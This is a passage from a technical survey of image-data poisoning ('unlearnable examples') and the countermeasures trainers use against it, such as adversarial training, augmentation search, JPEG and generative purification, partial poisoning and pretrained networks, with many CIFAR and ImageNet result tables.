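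With ρᵤ = 8/255 and ρₐ = 4/255, the noise limited a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 28.21% accuracy when the trainer used adversarial training with a bound of 1/255, 30.69% at 2/255 and 35.80% at 3/255. Without any countermeasure, accuracy was 27.09%, about twice what ordinary error-minimising noise allows, so making the noise resist adversarial training somewhat weakens it against an ordinary trainer. On a hundred ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 13.74% to 41.66% as the trainer's bound increased from 0 to 4/255, compared with 66.62% for clean data at 4/255.

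The protection also depends on the trainer's network, as this table for a trainer's bound of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 shows.

| Trainer's network | Clean images | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51% | 65.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.51% | 48.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79% | 40.65% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21% | 48.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27% | 81.48% |

The DenseNet-121 recovers almost completely. Fu and colleagues suspect that the network itself responds poorly to adversarial training, because its accuracy on clean data is also the lowest, but they leave the question open. An accuracy of 81% is still far better for a trainer than 48%.

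Fu and colleagues tested the 8/255 noise only against trainers' bounds of up to 4/255, and they conclude that the protector's bound must be larger than the trainer's. A trainer who suspects this kind of noise can raise ρ to 8/255, where the theorem applies again, and accept the nine-point loss. The protector could then use a larger perturbation. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training at 16/255 or 24/255 has trouble converging even on CIFAR-10, but noise of that size is much easier to see.

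The perturbations in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* also partly resist adversarial training, which reached 74.5% accuracy on the perturbed data. The paper describes this as 21.5 points below training on the original data and largely unusable in practice. That comparison overstates the effect of the poison because its baseline is ordinary training. Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 loses about nine points by itself, so the perturbations probably account for a little over half the gap.

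### One-pixel changes

Another way to get around the theorem is to violate its assumption about the size of the perturbation. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes a single pixel in each image, by any amount. All images of a class get the same colour at the same position, so the pixel predicts the label.

The method needs no surrogate model. For each class, it tries the eight extreme colours (every channel at 0 or 255) at every position in the image, which gives 8,192 candidates on CIFAR-10. It scores each candidate by dividing its average difference from the original pixel across the class by the variance of that difference, which favours candidates that differ strongly and by a similar amount in every image.

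If the protector changes a pixel's red value from 120 to 255, the value moves by 135 steps. A trainer with a bound of 8/255 can move it back by only 8, so the clean image is far outside the neighbourhood that adversarial training covers. Wu and colleagues combined the pixel change with error-minimising noise to make a dataset called CIFAR-10-S. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on it reached 10.61% accuracy, compared with 83.02% when trained on data with error-minimising noise alone.

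Chen and colleagues added one-pixel changes to SEP and compared the result with other versions of their poison. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with perturbations limited either to 8/255 on each pixel value or to an ℓ2 norm of 1.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 8/255 per value | Adversarial, ℓ2 norm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, 8/255 per value | 4.73% | 82.51% | 81.91% |
| SEP, ℓ2 norm of 1 | 3.67% | 81.52% | 81.89% |
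| SEP, both perturbations added | 5.05% | 81.54% | 82.25% |
| SEP, 8/255 per value, with one pixel | 3.43% | 13.19% | 71.01% |

Only the mixture with one pixel resists adversarial training, and only while the trainer keeps the usual bound. When the trainer limits the ℓ2 norm instead, accuracy recovers to 71%. An ℓ2 bound of 1 lets the trainer change one colour value across its full range, or all three values of one pixel by 58% of that range, which is often enough to disguise the marked pixel.

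The first row also shows that adversarial training can work even when the trainer's perturbation set doesn't contain every possible poison. A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the trainer's budget of 1, yet adversarial training still restores accuracy to 81.91%.

An experiment by Tao and colleagues shows how much the choice of allowed changes in adversarial training can matter. Each image in their dataset consists of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other. The digit 0 always appears with a car, and the digit 1 with a truck. A network learns the digits and ignores the photographs. Earlier researchers found that adversarial training with the same bound on every pixel didn't help. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph. When they scrambled the digits at test time, a VGG-16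 trained this way classified 91.2% of the images correctly, compared with 51.6% under the earlier approach.

They knew where the shortcut was, but a trainer facing an unknown poison doesn't, and would have to try several kinds of bound and compare the results on some trusted clean images. Compression may be easier, because JPEG at quality 10 undoes SEP and one-pixel changes when a protector uses either alone. Chen and colleagues didn't test compression on the mixture.

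### Ordinary augmentation and private training

Adversarial training is an extreme form of data augmentation, and milder forms are standard practice. Fowl and colleagues tested several milder forms on their class-targeted poison, including Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion; and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on SEP. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

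| Countermeasure | Adversarial poisoning | SEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25% | 4.73% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% | 9.95% |
| Random noise | 6.55% | 2.89% |
| Mixup | 15.86% | 10.06% |
| CutMix | 10.09% | 4.47% |
| Cutout | 8.11% | 5.51% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% | 4.60% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 83.01% | 82.51% |

None of the ordinary augmentations makes the data useful for training, probably because the perturbation covers the whole image. Cutout leaves most of the perturbation in place, and Mixup and CutMix combine the perturbations and labels of two images along with the images themselves, so the perturbation still predicts the label.

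Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise before each parameter update. This makes sense against an attacker who controls a few images, but here every image is poisoned, and limiting each one's influence leaves their combined effect intact. Fowl and colleagues tried only one setting, with clipping at 1.0 and noise of 0.005. More noise might weaken the poison further, but they note that the method often lowers accuracy heavily by itself.

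### Choosing the hardest augmentation

A trainer can use the central idea of adversarial training without its limit on changes to pixel values. UEraser (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) creates several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A shortcut gives a very low loss, so the alteration has probably damaged the shortcut in the version with the highest loss. UEraser uses three kinds of alteration: distortion with random cloud-like patterns, a randomly chosen standard transformation, and a shuffle of the colour channels. After an initial phase, it trains on one altered version per image.

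Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace this small, hand-picked set with a search over up to 18 operations, including rotations, colour changes, blurring and grayscale. Their method, GAA, works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected images until it has learned the shortcut, then freeze it.
2. At each of three stages, apply every operation to the image and blend the results, using adjustable weights.
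3. Adjust the weights by gradient steps that raise the surrogate's loss. Two penalties keep the altered image close to the original, one on pixel values and one on the features of a pretrained network.
4. Train the real model with operations drawn according to the final weights. For the first 50 of 200 passes over the data, use the highest-loss version of each image, as UEraser does.

Picking the highest-loss version matters a great deal. When Dang and colleagues trained on GAA's alterations without this last step, clean accuracy stayed near 25%.

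Dang and colleagues compared GAA with random choices from the same operations to measure the effect of the gradient search. They also ran UEraser with the same training schedule. The table shows clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAA learned its weights from error-minimising noise, and they then applied those weights to the other poisons.

| Training data | GAA | Random choice | UEraser |
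|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimising noise | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

UEraser beats GAA on all six poisons. On adversarial poisoning and SEP, its accuracy is also five to seven points higher than that of adversarial training at 8/255 in the tests above, although the training recipes differ. It lowers accuracy on clean data by about three points. GAA's figures for adversarial poisoning are identical to its figures for error-minimising noise, and the same is true of random choice. This looks like a copying error, so GAA's adversarial poisoning figures need checking.

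Dang and colleagues found that gradient search outperformed random choice when GAA learned from the same type of poison it was tested on. With weights learned on NTGA, GAA reached 85.88% accuracy, compared with 80.28% for random choice and 90.21% for UEraser. On error-minimising noise, the advantage over random choice was under three points for a ResNet-18 and disappeared for a ResNet-50 (83.09% against 83.21%). They attribute the gap between GAA and UEraser to errors in the approximate gradients GAA uses for operations that have no exact gradient.

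UEraser's accuracy depends on the order of its operations. On error-minimising noise, it ranged from 69.24% with a poor ordering to 83.88% with the best. Dang and colleagues also argue that a protector can prepare more easily for a short fixed list of operations than for a search over 18, because the search will find whichever operation the protector overlooked. They haven't tested this against a protector who designs a poison with GAA in mind.

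## Purification with learned models

In purification, the trainer uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce realistic pictures, to estimate the clean version of each released image. Any classifier can then train on these estimates in the ordinary way, and the trainer processes each image only once, however many classifiers follow. Adversarial training instead leaves the images as they are and changes how the network learns from them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* that purification reduces training time by about 70% compared with adversarial training.

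Unlike JPEG compression, which applies the same rounding rules to every dataset, a purifier learns what to discard. Purifiers differ mainly in the data they learn from.

### Autoencoders with a limited rate

An autoencoder squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. In the variational kind (VAE), an encoder turns the released image x′ into a mean and a spread for each number in the code, draws the code z from them, and passes it to a decoder, which produces the rebuilt image x̃. Training minimises

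$$\sum_{x'}\lVert x'-\tilde x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\big(\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)),\,R\big)$$

- The first term is the error in the rebuilt image.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution is from standard normal noise. Pure noise would tell the decoder nothing about the image, so this term limits the information that passes through, called the rate.
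- R is the target rate, below which the penalty stops falling.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, found that a VAE with a low rate removes protective perturbations better than JPEG does at the same picture quality. They explain this by what it takes to encode a feature that predicts the label. Suppose a feature has mean +m in one class and −m in the other, with standard deviation σ in both, and let r = m/σ. After rescaling the feature to variance 1, its divergence from a standard normal satisfies

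$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

A feature with r = 0.5 predicts the class correctly 69% of the time and uses at most 0.11 units of the rate. A feature with r = 10 predicts it correctly almost every time but needs at least 1.61 units. A tight limit on the rate therefore leaves the weak feature almost intact and distorts the strong one. Most poisons rely on strong features, which differ sharply between classes and vary little within them. Few natural features predict the label this well, but any that did would be distorted too.

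The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that estimates the perturbation. This decoder receives the code plus a learned vector for the image's class and learns to reproduce the residual x′ − x̃, which contains most of the perturbation when the rate is low. The trainer subtracts this estimate, trains a new D-VAE on the result with a looser rate limit, subtracts again, and keeps the rebuilt images. The method needs only the protected images and their labels.

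Yu, Wang and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CIFAR-10. The first-stage subtraction alone gave 93.5% accuracy on synthetic separable noise, but only 21.1% on adversarial poisoning and 4.8% on SEP. Without the first stage, accuracy was 66.8% on the synthetic noise and about 91% on the other two. Adversarial perturbations differ too much from image to image for a class vector to describe them, but the rebuilding step removes them.

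With both stages of D-VAE, a ResNet-18 reached between 86.4% and 91.8% accuracy on eight poisons, averaging 90.0%, compared with 82.6% for JPEG. D-VAE lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.3 points, compared with nine for JPEG. On a hundred ImageNet classes, D-VAE came within about four points of the accuracy reached with clean data, but it beat compression by only two to three points on error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning. The paper's compression figures for the other two poisons match those in its CIFAR-100 table exactly, so they look like a copying error.

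### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, use one to purify data with a method called AVATAR. They first add noise to the protected image:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step to produce the purified image.

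On CIFAR-10, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 steps out of 255, five times the largest change the protector may make. It hides the protective perturbation, but shapes and colours that extend over many pixels survive. The model then fills in the lost detail with patterns common in its training images, which normally contain no protective perturbations. The noise must be strong enough to hide the perturbation without destroying the image's content.

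Dolatabadi and colleagues also present a theorem about this trade-off. It bounds the average squared error of the purified image by 2(μ+1)Δ, provided that

$$2\log\frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\ \le\ t^*\beta_{t^*}\ \le\ \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

where d is the number of pixel values, t*β measures the amount of noise, μ is a constant and Δ is an average squared distance between images. They conclude that a protector can resist purification only with larger, more visible perturbations.

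The theorem gives this conclusion little support. For a CIFAR-10 image with the usual perturbation bound, 2‖δ‖² is at most 24 (on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use), while 4d is 12,288, so the perturbation hardly affects the noise required. The two limits are also compatible only if μΔ is at least about 2.8d. The theorem's upper bound on the squared error is then at least 5.6 per pixel value, but the squared difference can never exceed 4.

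The experiments are much more convincing. This table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including their own tests of compression.

| Training data | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.50% | 92.89% | 84.99% | 90.16% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.75% | 83.30% | 82.87% | 89.43% |
| NTGA | 11.49% | 63.21% | 79.26% | 87.95% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.85% | 92.09% | 84.65% | 90.95% |
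| Robust error-minimising noise | 20.50% | 75.84% | 83.66% | 88.49% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 7.86% | 9.57% | 83.44% | 90.71% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 10.82% | 57.13% | 69.03% | 85.69% |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.09% | 35.88% | 85.03% | 91.57% |

AVATAR beats JPEG on every poison, by 5 to 17 points. Grayscale still does slightly better on error-minimising noise, with almost no computation.

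Larger images are harder to purify. On a hundred ImageNet classes, training on clean data gave 80.1% accuracy. AVATAR restored accuracy to 76.5% on adversarial poisoning, but only to 59.9% on synthetic noise and 39.8% on robust error-minimising noise. NTGA reduced accuracy only to 74.7%, and purification reduced it further, to 71.1%.

### What the diffusion model has to learn from

The diffusion model in the table was trained on the original CIFAR-10 training set, which a real trainer would not have. When Dolatabadi and colleagues instead trained the diffusion model on one part of the data and protected another, the results did not change. When they purified protected CIFAR-10 with a public model trained on small ImageNet images, accuracy was still between 83.0% and 90.6%. Purification failed when the diffusion model's own training images carried the perturbation. A model trained on adversarially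 poisoned CIFAR-10 restored accuracy on that poison to only 35.1%.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the trainer can collect some similar, unprotected images without labels. At each denoising step, their method moves the image slightly towards the released one, as measured by pixel differences and by the features of a pretrained network. This keeps more of the content, because the released image is very close to the original. They repeat a weak purification several times instead of adding a lot of noise once.

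With 10,000 unlabelled images, the method gave test accuracies between 90.8% and 93.1% on four types of CIFAR-10 poison. The images were the CIFAR-10 test set, which was also used to measure accuracy, so these figures may be slightly too high. Tests with other images make this less of a concern. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 gave 92.1% on error-minimising noise, and one trained only on photographs of house numbers gave 89.3%, though its purified images were blurrier. On protected CIFAR-100, the house-number model gave 52.9%, below the 56.0% from JPEG compression.

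Purification also improved training without labels. Against a poison designed for contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, it raised accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% on clean data.

### Bridges trained on pairs

A trainer who has protected and unprotected copies of the same pictures can learn the difference directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, point out that public protection services make such pairs easy to obtain. Glaze, for example, is a free program that artists use to alter paintings so that image generators cannot imitate their style, and it accepts any picture from anyone.

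Wang, Lu and colleagues assume that the trainer has a large protected collection, a few unprotected pictures of the same kind, and access to the protection service without knowledge of how it works. The trainer does not have the originals of the protected pictures. The unprotected pictures might be photographs that friends took at a party, or ones the owner posted before starting to use protection. The trainer submits them to the service and receives their protected versions. They call this protection leakage.

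They then train a diffusion bridge on the pairs. An ordinary diffusion process turns a picture into pure noise, whereas a bridge turns an unprotected picture into its protected version, with some randomness along the way. The network learns to run this process backwards, so it can estimate the original from a new protected picture. The pictures in each pair differ only in the perturbation, so the network only has to learn to remove that. Each step also uses the protected picture as a reference for the content.

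The purified image was closer to the original than the protected image was. The other purifiers tested moved images further from the originals, even though classifiers learned well from the purified images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that purifiers used to clean a model's inputs at test time mostly smooth perturbations out and seldom reverse them.

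Wang, Lu and colleagues compared four purifiers on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 reached 94.01% on clean data.

| Poison | Protected | D-VAE | AVATAR | Jiang and colleagues | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.10% | 88.63% | 89.04% | 91.63% | 93.76% | 93.81% |
| NTGA | 12.87% | 87.88% | 88.50% | 91.57% | 94.07% | 93.93% |
| Error-minimising noise | 23.79% | 88.75% | 88.46% | 90.69% | 93.64% | 93.87% |
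| Robust error-minimising noise | 20.96% | 83.07% | 89.66% | 90.39% | 84.34% | 93.50% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 9.51% | 83.22% | 90.76% | 91.60% | 86.81% | 92.91% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.85% | 90.04% | 89.05% | 91.22% | 93.76% | 93.93% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.52% | 90.22% | 91.41% | 92.07% | 93.86% | 93.56% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 13.67% | 89.48% | 87.87% | 58.60% | 93.31% | 93.50% |

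Purification with 500 pairs almost completely undoes most of the poisons. For synthetic noise, 100 pairs were enough to reach 93% accuracy. Adversarial poisoning takes the most pairs to remove, probably because its perturbation depends on the content of each image. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under this poison reached 62.8% with 500 pairs and 71.0% with 4,000, compared with 74.3% for clean data.

Jiang and colleagues' method probably scores low on the one-pixel shortcut because its guidance pulls the image back towards the released version, which contains the changed pixel. D-VAE does seven points worse on adversarial poisoning here than in its own paper, but it still comes close to JPEG.

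Wang, Lu and colleagues got far higher accuracy by using 500 unprotected images to make pairs than by adding the same images to the protected training set. Averaged over nine poisons, accuracy was 91.9% with the pairs and 49.3% with the added images.

BridgePure also worked on larger images. On a hundred ImageNet classes, where training on clean data gave 66.2% accuracy, BridgePure trained on 500 pairs restored accuracy to 65.9% for error-minimising noise and 62.8% for adversarial poisoning. For paintings protected with Glaze or the similar tool Mist, it needed only five or ten pairs to remove the visible disturbances from an image generator's imitations of a consenting artist's work.

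### Limits of the bridge

BridgePure's figures are the best of four settings for each CIFAR poison, so they apply to a trainer who can tell which setting works best. Most of the pairs were also made under slightly easier conditions than the threat model describes. For methods such as error-minimising noise, which optimise over a whole dataset, Wang, Lu and colleagues perturbed the trainer's extra images together with the protected ones, whereas a real service would process them separately.

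They repeated the test on three poisons with separate processing. The class-wise version of error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut failed as before. Adversarial poisoning held accuracy to 80.2% with 500 pairs, but 4,000 pairs again restored it to 93.1%. They did not repeat the test for error-minimising noise with a separate perturbation for each image, or for its robust version.

The bridge can also purify poorly when its training pairs differ from the target images. When it learned from CIFAR-100 pairs and purified CIFAR-10, accuracy was above 90% for synthetic noise and the one-pixel shortcut, whose patterns are regular. Accuracy was 78.2% for adversarial poisoning and only 30.2% for robust error-minimising noise. JPEG achieves far higher accuracy on the latter without any extra data. Pairs made with a different classification poison from the one on the target images were also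 of limited use.

Computation is another obstacle. Training a bridge on CIFAR-10 took about 22 hours on one graphics card, and purifying 64 ImageNet pictures took 138 seconds. At that speed, one card would need about 25 days to purify a million pictures, whereas JPEG compression takes a tiny fraction of that time. Wang, Ni and colleagues consider generative purification effective but hard to use at scale, because it needs complex networks and extra data.

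### How protectors have responded

A protector could optimise perturbations to survive purification, as Liu, Zhao and Larson tried to do with JPEG. A common shortcut is to compute gradients as if the countermeasure left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that the shortcut works fairly well for blurring and JPEG, but much less well for diffusion models, which considerably alter even clean pictures.

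Two methods from 2025 report progress, both against image generators adapted to a particular person or style. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) adds two kinds of guidance to the search for perturbations so that they stay effective after diffusion purification, but it assumes full access to the models involved, and whether it transfers to unknown models is an open question. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) perturbs a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, and reports resistance to purification over a range of noise levels. Neither result shows that a poison for classifiers would survive purification. In May 2025, Wang, Lu and colleagues knew of no availability attack that could effectively resist diffusion purification. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still finds that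 researchers test most protections only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents.

Mixing poisons doesn't help either. When Wang, Lu and colleagues applied one of five poisons at random to each CIFAR-10 image, a ResNet-18 reached 61.6% accuracy without countermeasures, so the protection was already much weaker. A bridge trained on 500 mixed pairs then raised accuracy to 93.1%.

They suggest restricting the service instead, so that it runs only online, checks that users own what they submit, and lets each artist protect work only in a registered style. That could make it harder to collect pairs for a particular painter. It would do much less for ordinary photographs, because a trainer who wants to purify protected pictures of dogs can take a few hundred photographs of other dogs and submit them as their rightful owner.

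## Partly protected data and pretrained models

Most of the low accuracies reported above come from experiments in which the protector perturbed every training image and the trainer's network started from random parameters. Few real trainers work under these conditions, because they collect images from many sources and usually start from a network that someone else has pretrained on a large dataset.

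### What the protected images add

When only part of a dataset is poisoned, the useful comparison is between training on the mixture and training on its clean part alone. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 80% clean images and 20% adversarially poisoned ones, and it reached 93.65% accuracy. A network trained on the clean 80% alone reached 93.90%, so the poison worked even though accuracy stayed high, because the protected images contributed nothing, which is what their owner wants.

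| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Fowl and colleagues conclude that a trainer would do just as well by discarding the protected images. This holds on CIFAR-10 once a fifth of the images are clean. In the first row, the 45,000 protected images add three points, but the same number of clean images would have added about twelve. Since 5,000 more clean images add 5.6 points, the protected ones help less than 3,000 clean ones would.

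In every row of the table, poisoning failed to ruin the trainer's model. Liu, Zhao and Larson looked at final accuracy, so they concluded that poisons work only when they cover a very large share of the data. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, they measured an accuracy of 88.42% for adversarial poisoning and 87.82% for SEP. They did not train on the clean 20% alone, but Fowl and colleagues reported 87.90% for that, so both poisons seem to have kept the trainer from gaining much from the poisoned data.

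Countermeasures can make protected images useful for training again. When 90% of the images carried error-minimising noise, converting every image to grayscale raised accuracy from 79.57% to 89.69%. With adversarial poisoning at the same proportion, JPEG compression at quality 10 lowered accuracy from 85.98% to 84.36%, probably because it also damaged the clean images. A trainer who knew which images were protected could compress only those.

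### Raising the Bayes error

Error-minimising noise protects data less well than adversarial poisoning when the protected data is mixed with clean data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on a clean half of CIFAR-10 and got 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half, protected with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, raised accuracy to 92.51%. Training on the full clean dataset gave 95.12%, so the protected half provided about a third of the improvement it would have provided unprotected.

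They wanted a poison that would lower accuracy even in a mixture, and chose to maximise the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate on the data. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability of each label for every image. Their method estimates those probabilities from the image's neighbours:

$$\hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\max_c\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[y_j=c]\;s(x'_j,x'_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x'_j,x'_i)}\right)$$

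- x′ᵢ is a training image after perturbation, and yᵢ is its label.
- s is a similarity score, which is high when a ResNet-18 computes similar features for two images.
- The fraction is the share of an image's total similarity that belongs to images of class c.

A dog picture adds 0.1 to the sum if 90% of its similarity belongs to other dogs, and 0.4 if a perturbation makes it resemble cats as well and the dog share falls to 60%. The protector raises the estimate with projected gradient steps within the usual bound of 8/255. When only some of the images are protected, those the protector doesn't control keep a perturbation of zero but still count as neighbours, so the protected images can move towards clean images of other classes.

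With half of CIFAR-10 protected this way, accuracy fell to 69.68%, more than 21 points below the accuracy from training on the clean half alone. Protecting the whole set reduced it to 28.12%. Adversarial poisoning is far stronger on a fully protected set but changes accuracy by only 0.28 points in a half-and-half mixture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not test adversarial poisoning, and a difference this large should be tested independently.

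The word "provably" in the title overstates the result. The theorem says that, with a suitable step size, the search never lowers the estimate of the minimum possible classification error below its starting value, even when some images stay fixed. It does not bound a trained network's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.7% to 24.5%, but people can still recognise the pictures, so a classifier with a low error rate on them must exist. The estimate describes how one network's features overlap. Even a true minimum error of 24.5% would not explain why a network trained on the images gets 72% of clean images wrong. A likelier explanation is that the images acquire features of other classes but keep their own labels, as in adversarial poisoning.

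The owner may still benefit if the trainer notices the damage. A trainer who uses clean test images to compare models trained with and without a suspicious batch will see that the batch lowers accuracy and leave it out.

### One class or one person

Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model classifies the particular people or objects the protector cares about. Liu, Zhao and Larson poisoned every car image in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The table gives the results for the car class.

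| Poison on the car class | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 93.9% |
| SEP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.1% | 48.6% | 94.3% |
| NTGA | 51.7% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 67.3% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Autoregressive noise | 97.7% | 97.6% | 94.6% |

If the network still classifies the other classes correctly about 94% of the time, its overall accuracy is about 85% even though it recognises no clean cars. The owner of the car pictures gets the same result as if the trainer had never collected them. The poisons rank very differently when they cover only one class than when they cover all the data. Autoregressive noise, which holds a network to about 13% accuracy when it covers all of CIFAR-10, gives a single class no protection. JPEG compression restores accuracy on the class almost completely,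 whichever poison the protector used.

Fowl and colleagues tested how well individual people could be protected in WebFace, a collection of face photographs, following a design by Huang and colleagues. They randomly chose 50 people to protect and left the photographs of the other 10,525 unchanged. They made class-targeted adversarial examples, pushing each protected person's photographs towards another identity, and trained a new face-recognition network on the combined set. Without protection, the network identified these 50 people in 86% of test photographs. Error-minimising noise reduced this to 16%, and the adversarial examples to 8%.

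The protected people make up less than 0.5% of the dataset, so a fall in their accuracy from 86% to 8% lowers the average over everyone by less than half a percentage point, and the trainer has little reason to look for a problem. This is the best result in this literature for someone who can perturb only their own pictures, but the experiment's setup favoured the protector in two ways.

The surrogate was a network already trained on WebFace, whereas a private person would have to use a model trained on other people's faces. The protector also perturbed every training picture of the 50 people, so the 8% figure does not apply to someone with years of unprotected pictures online. Many face-recognition systems compare the features of a new photograph with those of a stored one instead of learning identities as classes. A network trained on 10,525 other people may compute good features for a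 protected person too, and it would then need just one clean photograph to recognise them.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A pretrained network already has detectors for edges, textures and object parts, so it depends less on shortcuts. *When Priors Backfire* (ICLR 2026) tested how much protection remains when the trainer starts from a pretrained network. The trainer takes a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replaces its last layer to match the new classes, and continues training all its layers on the protected data. The table compares this with training from scratch.

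| Training data | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | not given | 84.10% | 55.73% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% |
| *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% |
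| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% |

Apart from BAIT, the study's own method, only the game-theoretic poison still protected CIFAR-10 well, and it hardly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Larger pretrained networks were even more resistant to the poisons. A pretrained vision transformer reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on data altered with one of them.

The clean accuracies are low, and on CIFAR-10 the pretrained network is about ten points below the usual 94%. The study used a learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the parameters fairly close to their pretrained values and may help the network ignore the poison. A trainer who uses this method gives up some accuracy for resistance to the poison, much as with JPEG compression.

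Two further experiments support the view that the pretrained layers cause the recovery. In the first, replacing these layers one by one with random layers steadily lowered accuracy on the protected data. The second measured how far the parameters moved during training on data with error-minimising noise. A randomly initialised network hardly changed, because it soon fitted the labels through the noise, while the pretrained network changed about as much as it did on clean data.

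Giving the protector a pretrained surrogate does not make the older methods effective. The trainer's network still reached 59.84% accuracy against error-minimising noise, compared with 61.82% without the pretrained surrogate, and 56.08% against the robust version, compared with 74.46%.

### BAIT: patterns that override the picture

BAIT looks for perturbations strong enough to change a pretrained network's answer whatever the picture contains. Its two problems are

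$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\theta^*},\,x^{i}+\delta^{j},\,y^{j})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta,\,x^{i}+\delta^{i},\,y^{i})\big]$$

where xⁱ is a picture of class i, δⁱ is the perturbation that all pictures of class i share, and j is a different class.

The inner problem simulates the trainer by training a pretrained surrogate on truck pictures that carry the truck perturbation and the label "truck". The outer problem adds the truck perturbation to a dog picture and adjusts the perturbation until the surrogate classifies the picture as a truck. If this works, the perturbation overrides the dog features the surrogate has learned. The protector then releases truck pictures with the truck perturbation, so the perturbation matches the label, unlike in adversarial poisoning, where it pushes the picture towards a wrong class.

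A generator network produces the perturbations, and the protector alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the perturbations. The formulation allows several surrogate updates before each change to the perturbations, but the reported experiments use one. The protector chooses class j in three stages, starting with the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with two and 14.40% with all three.

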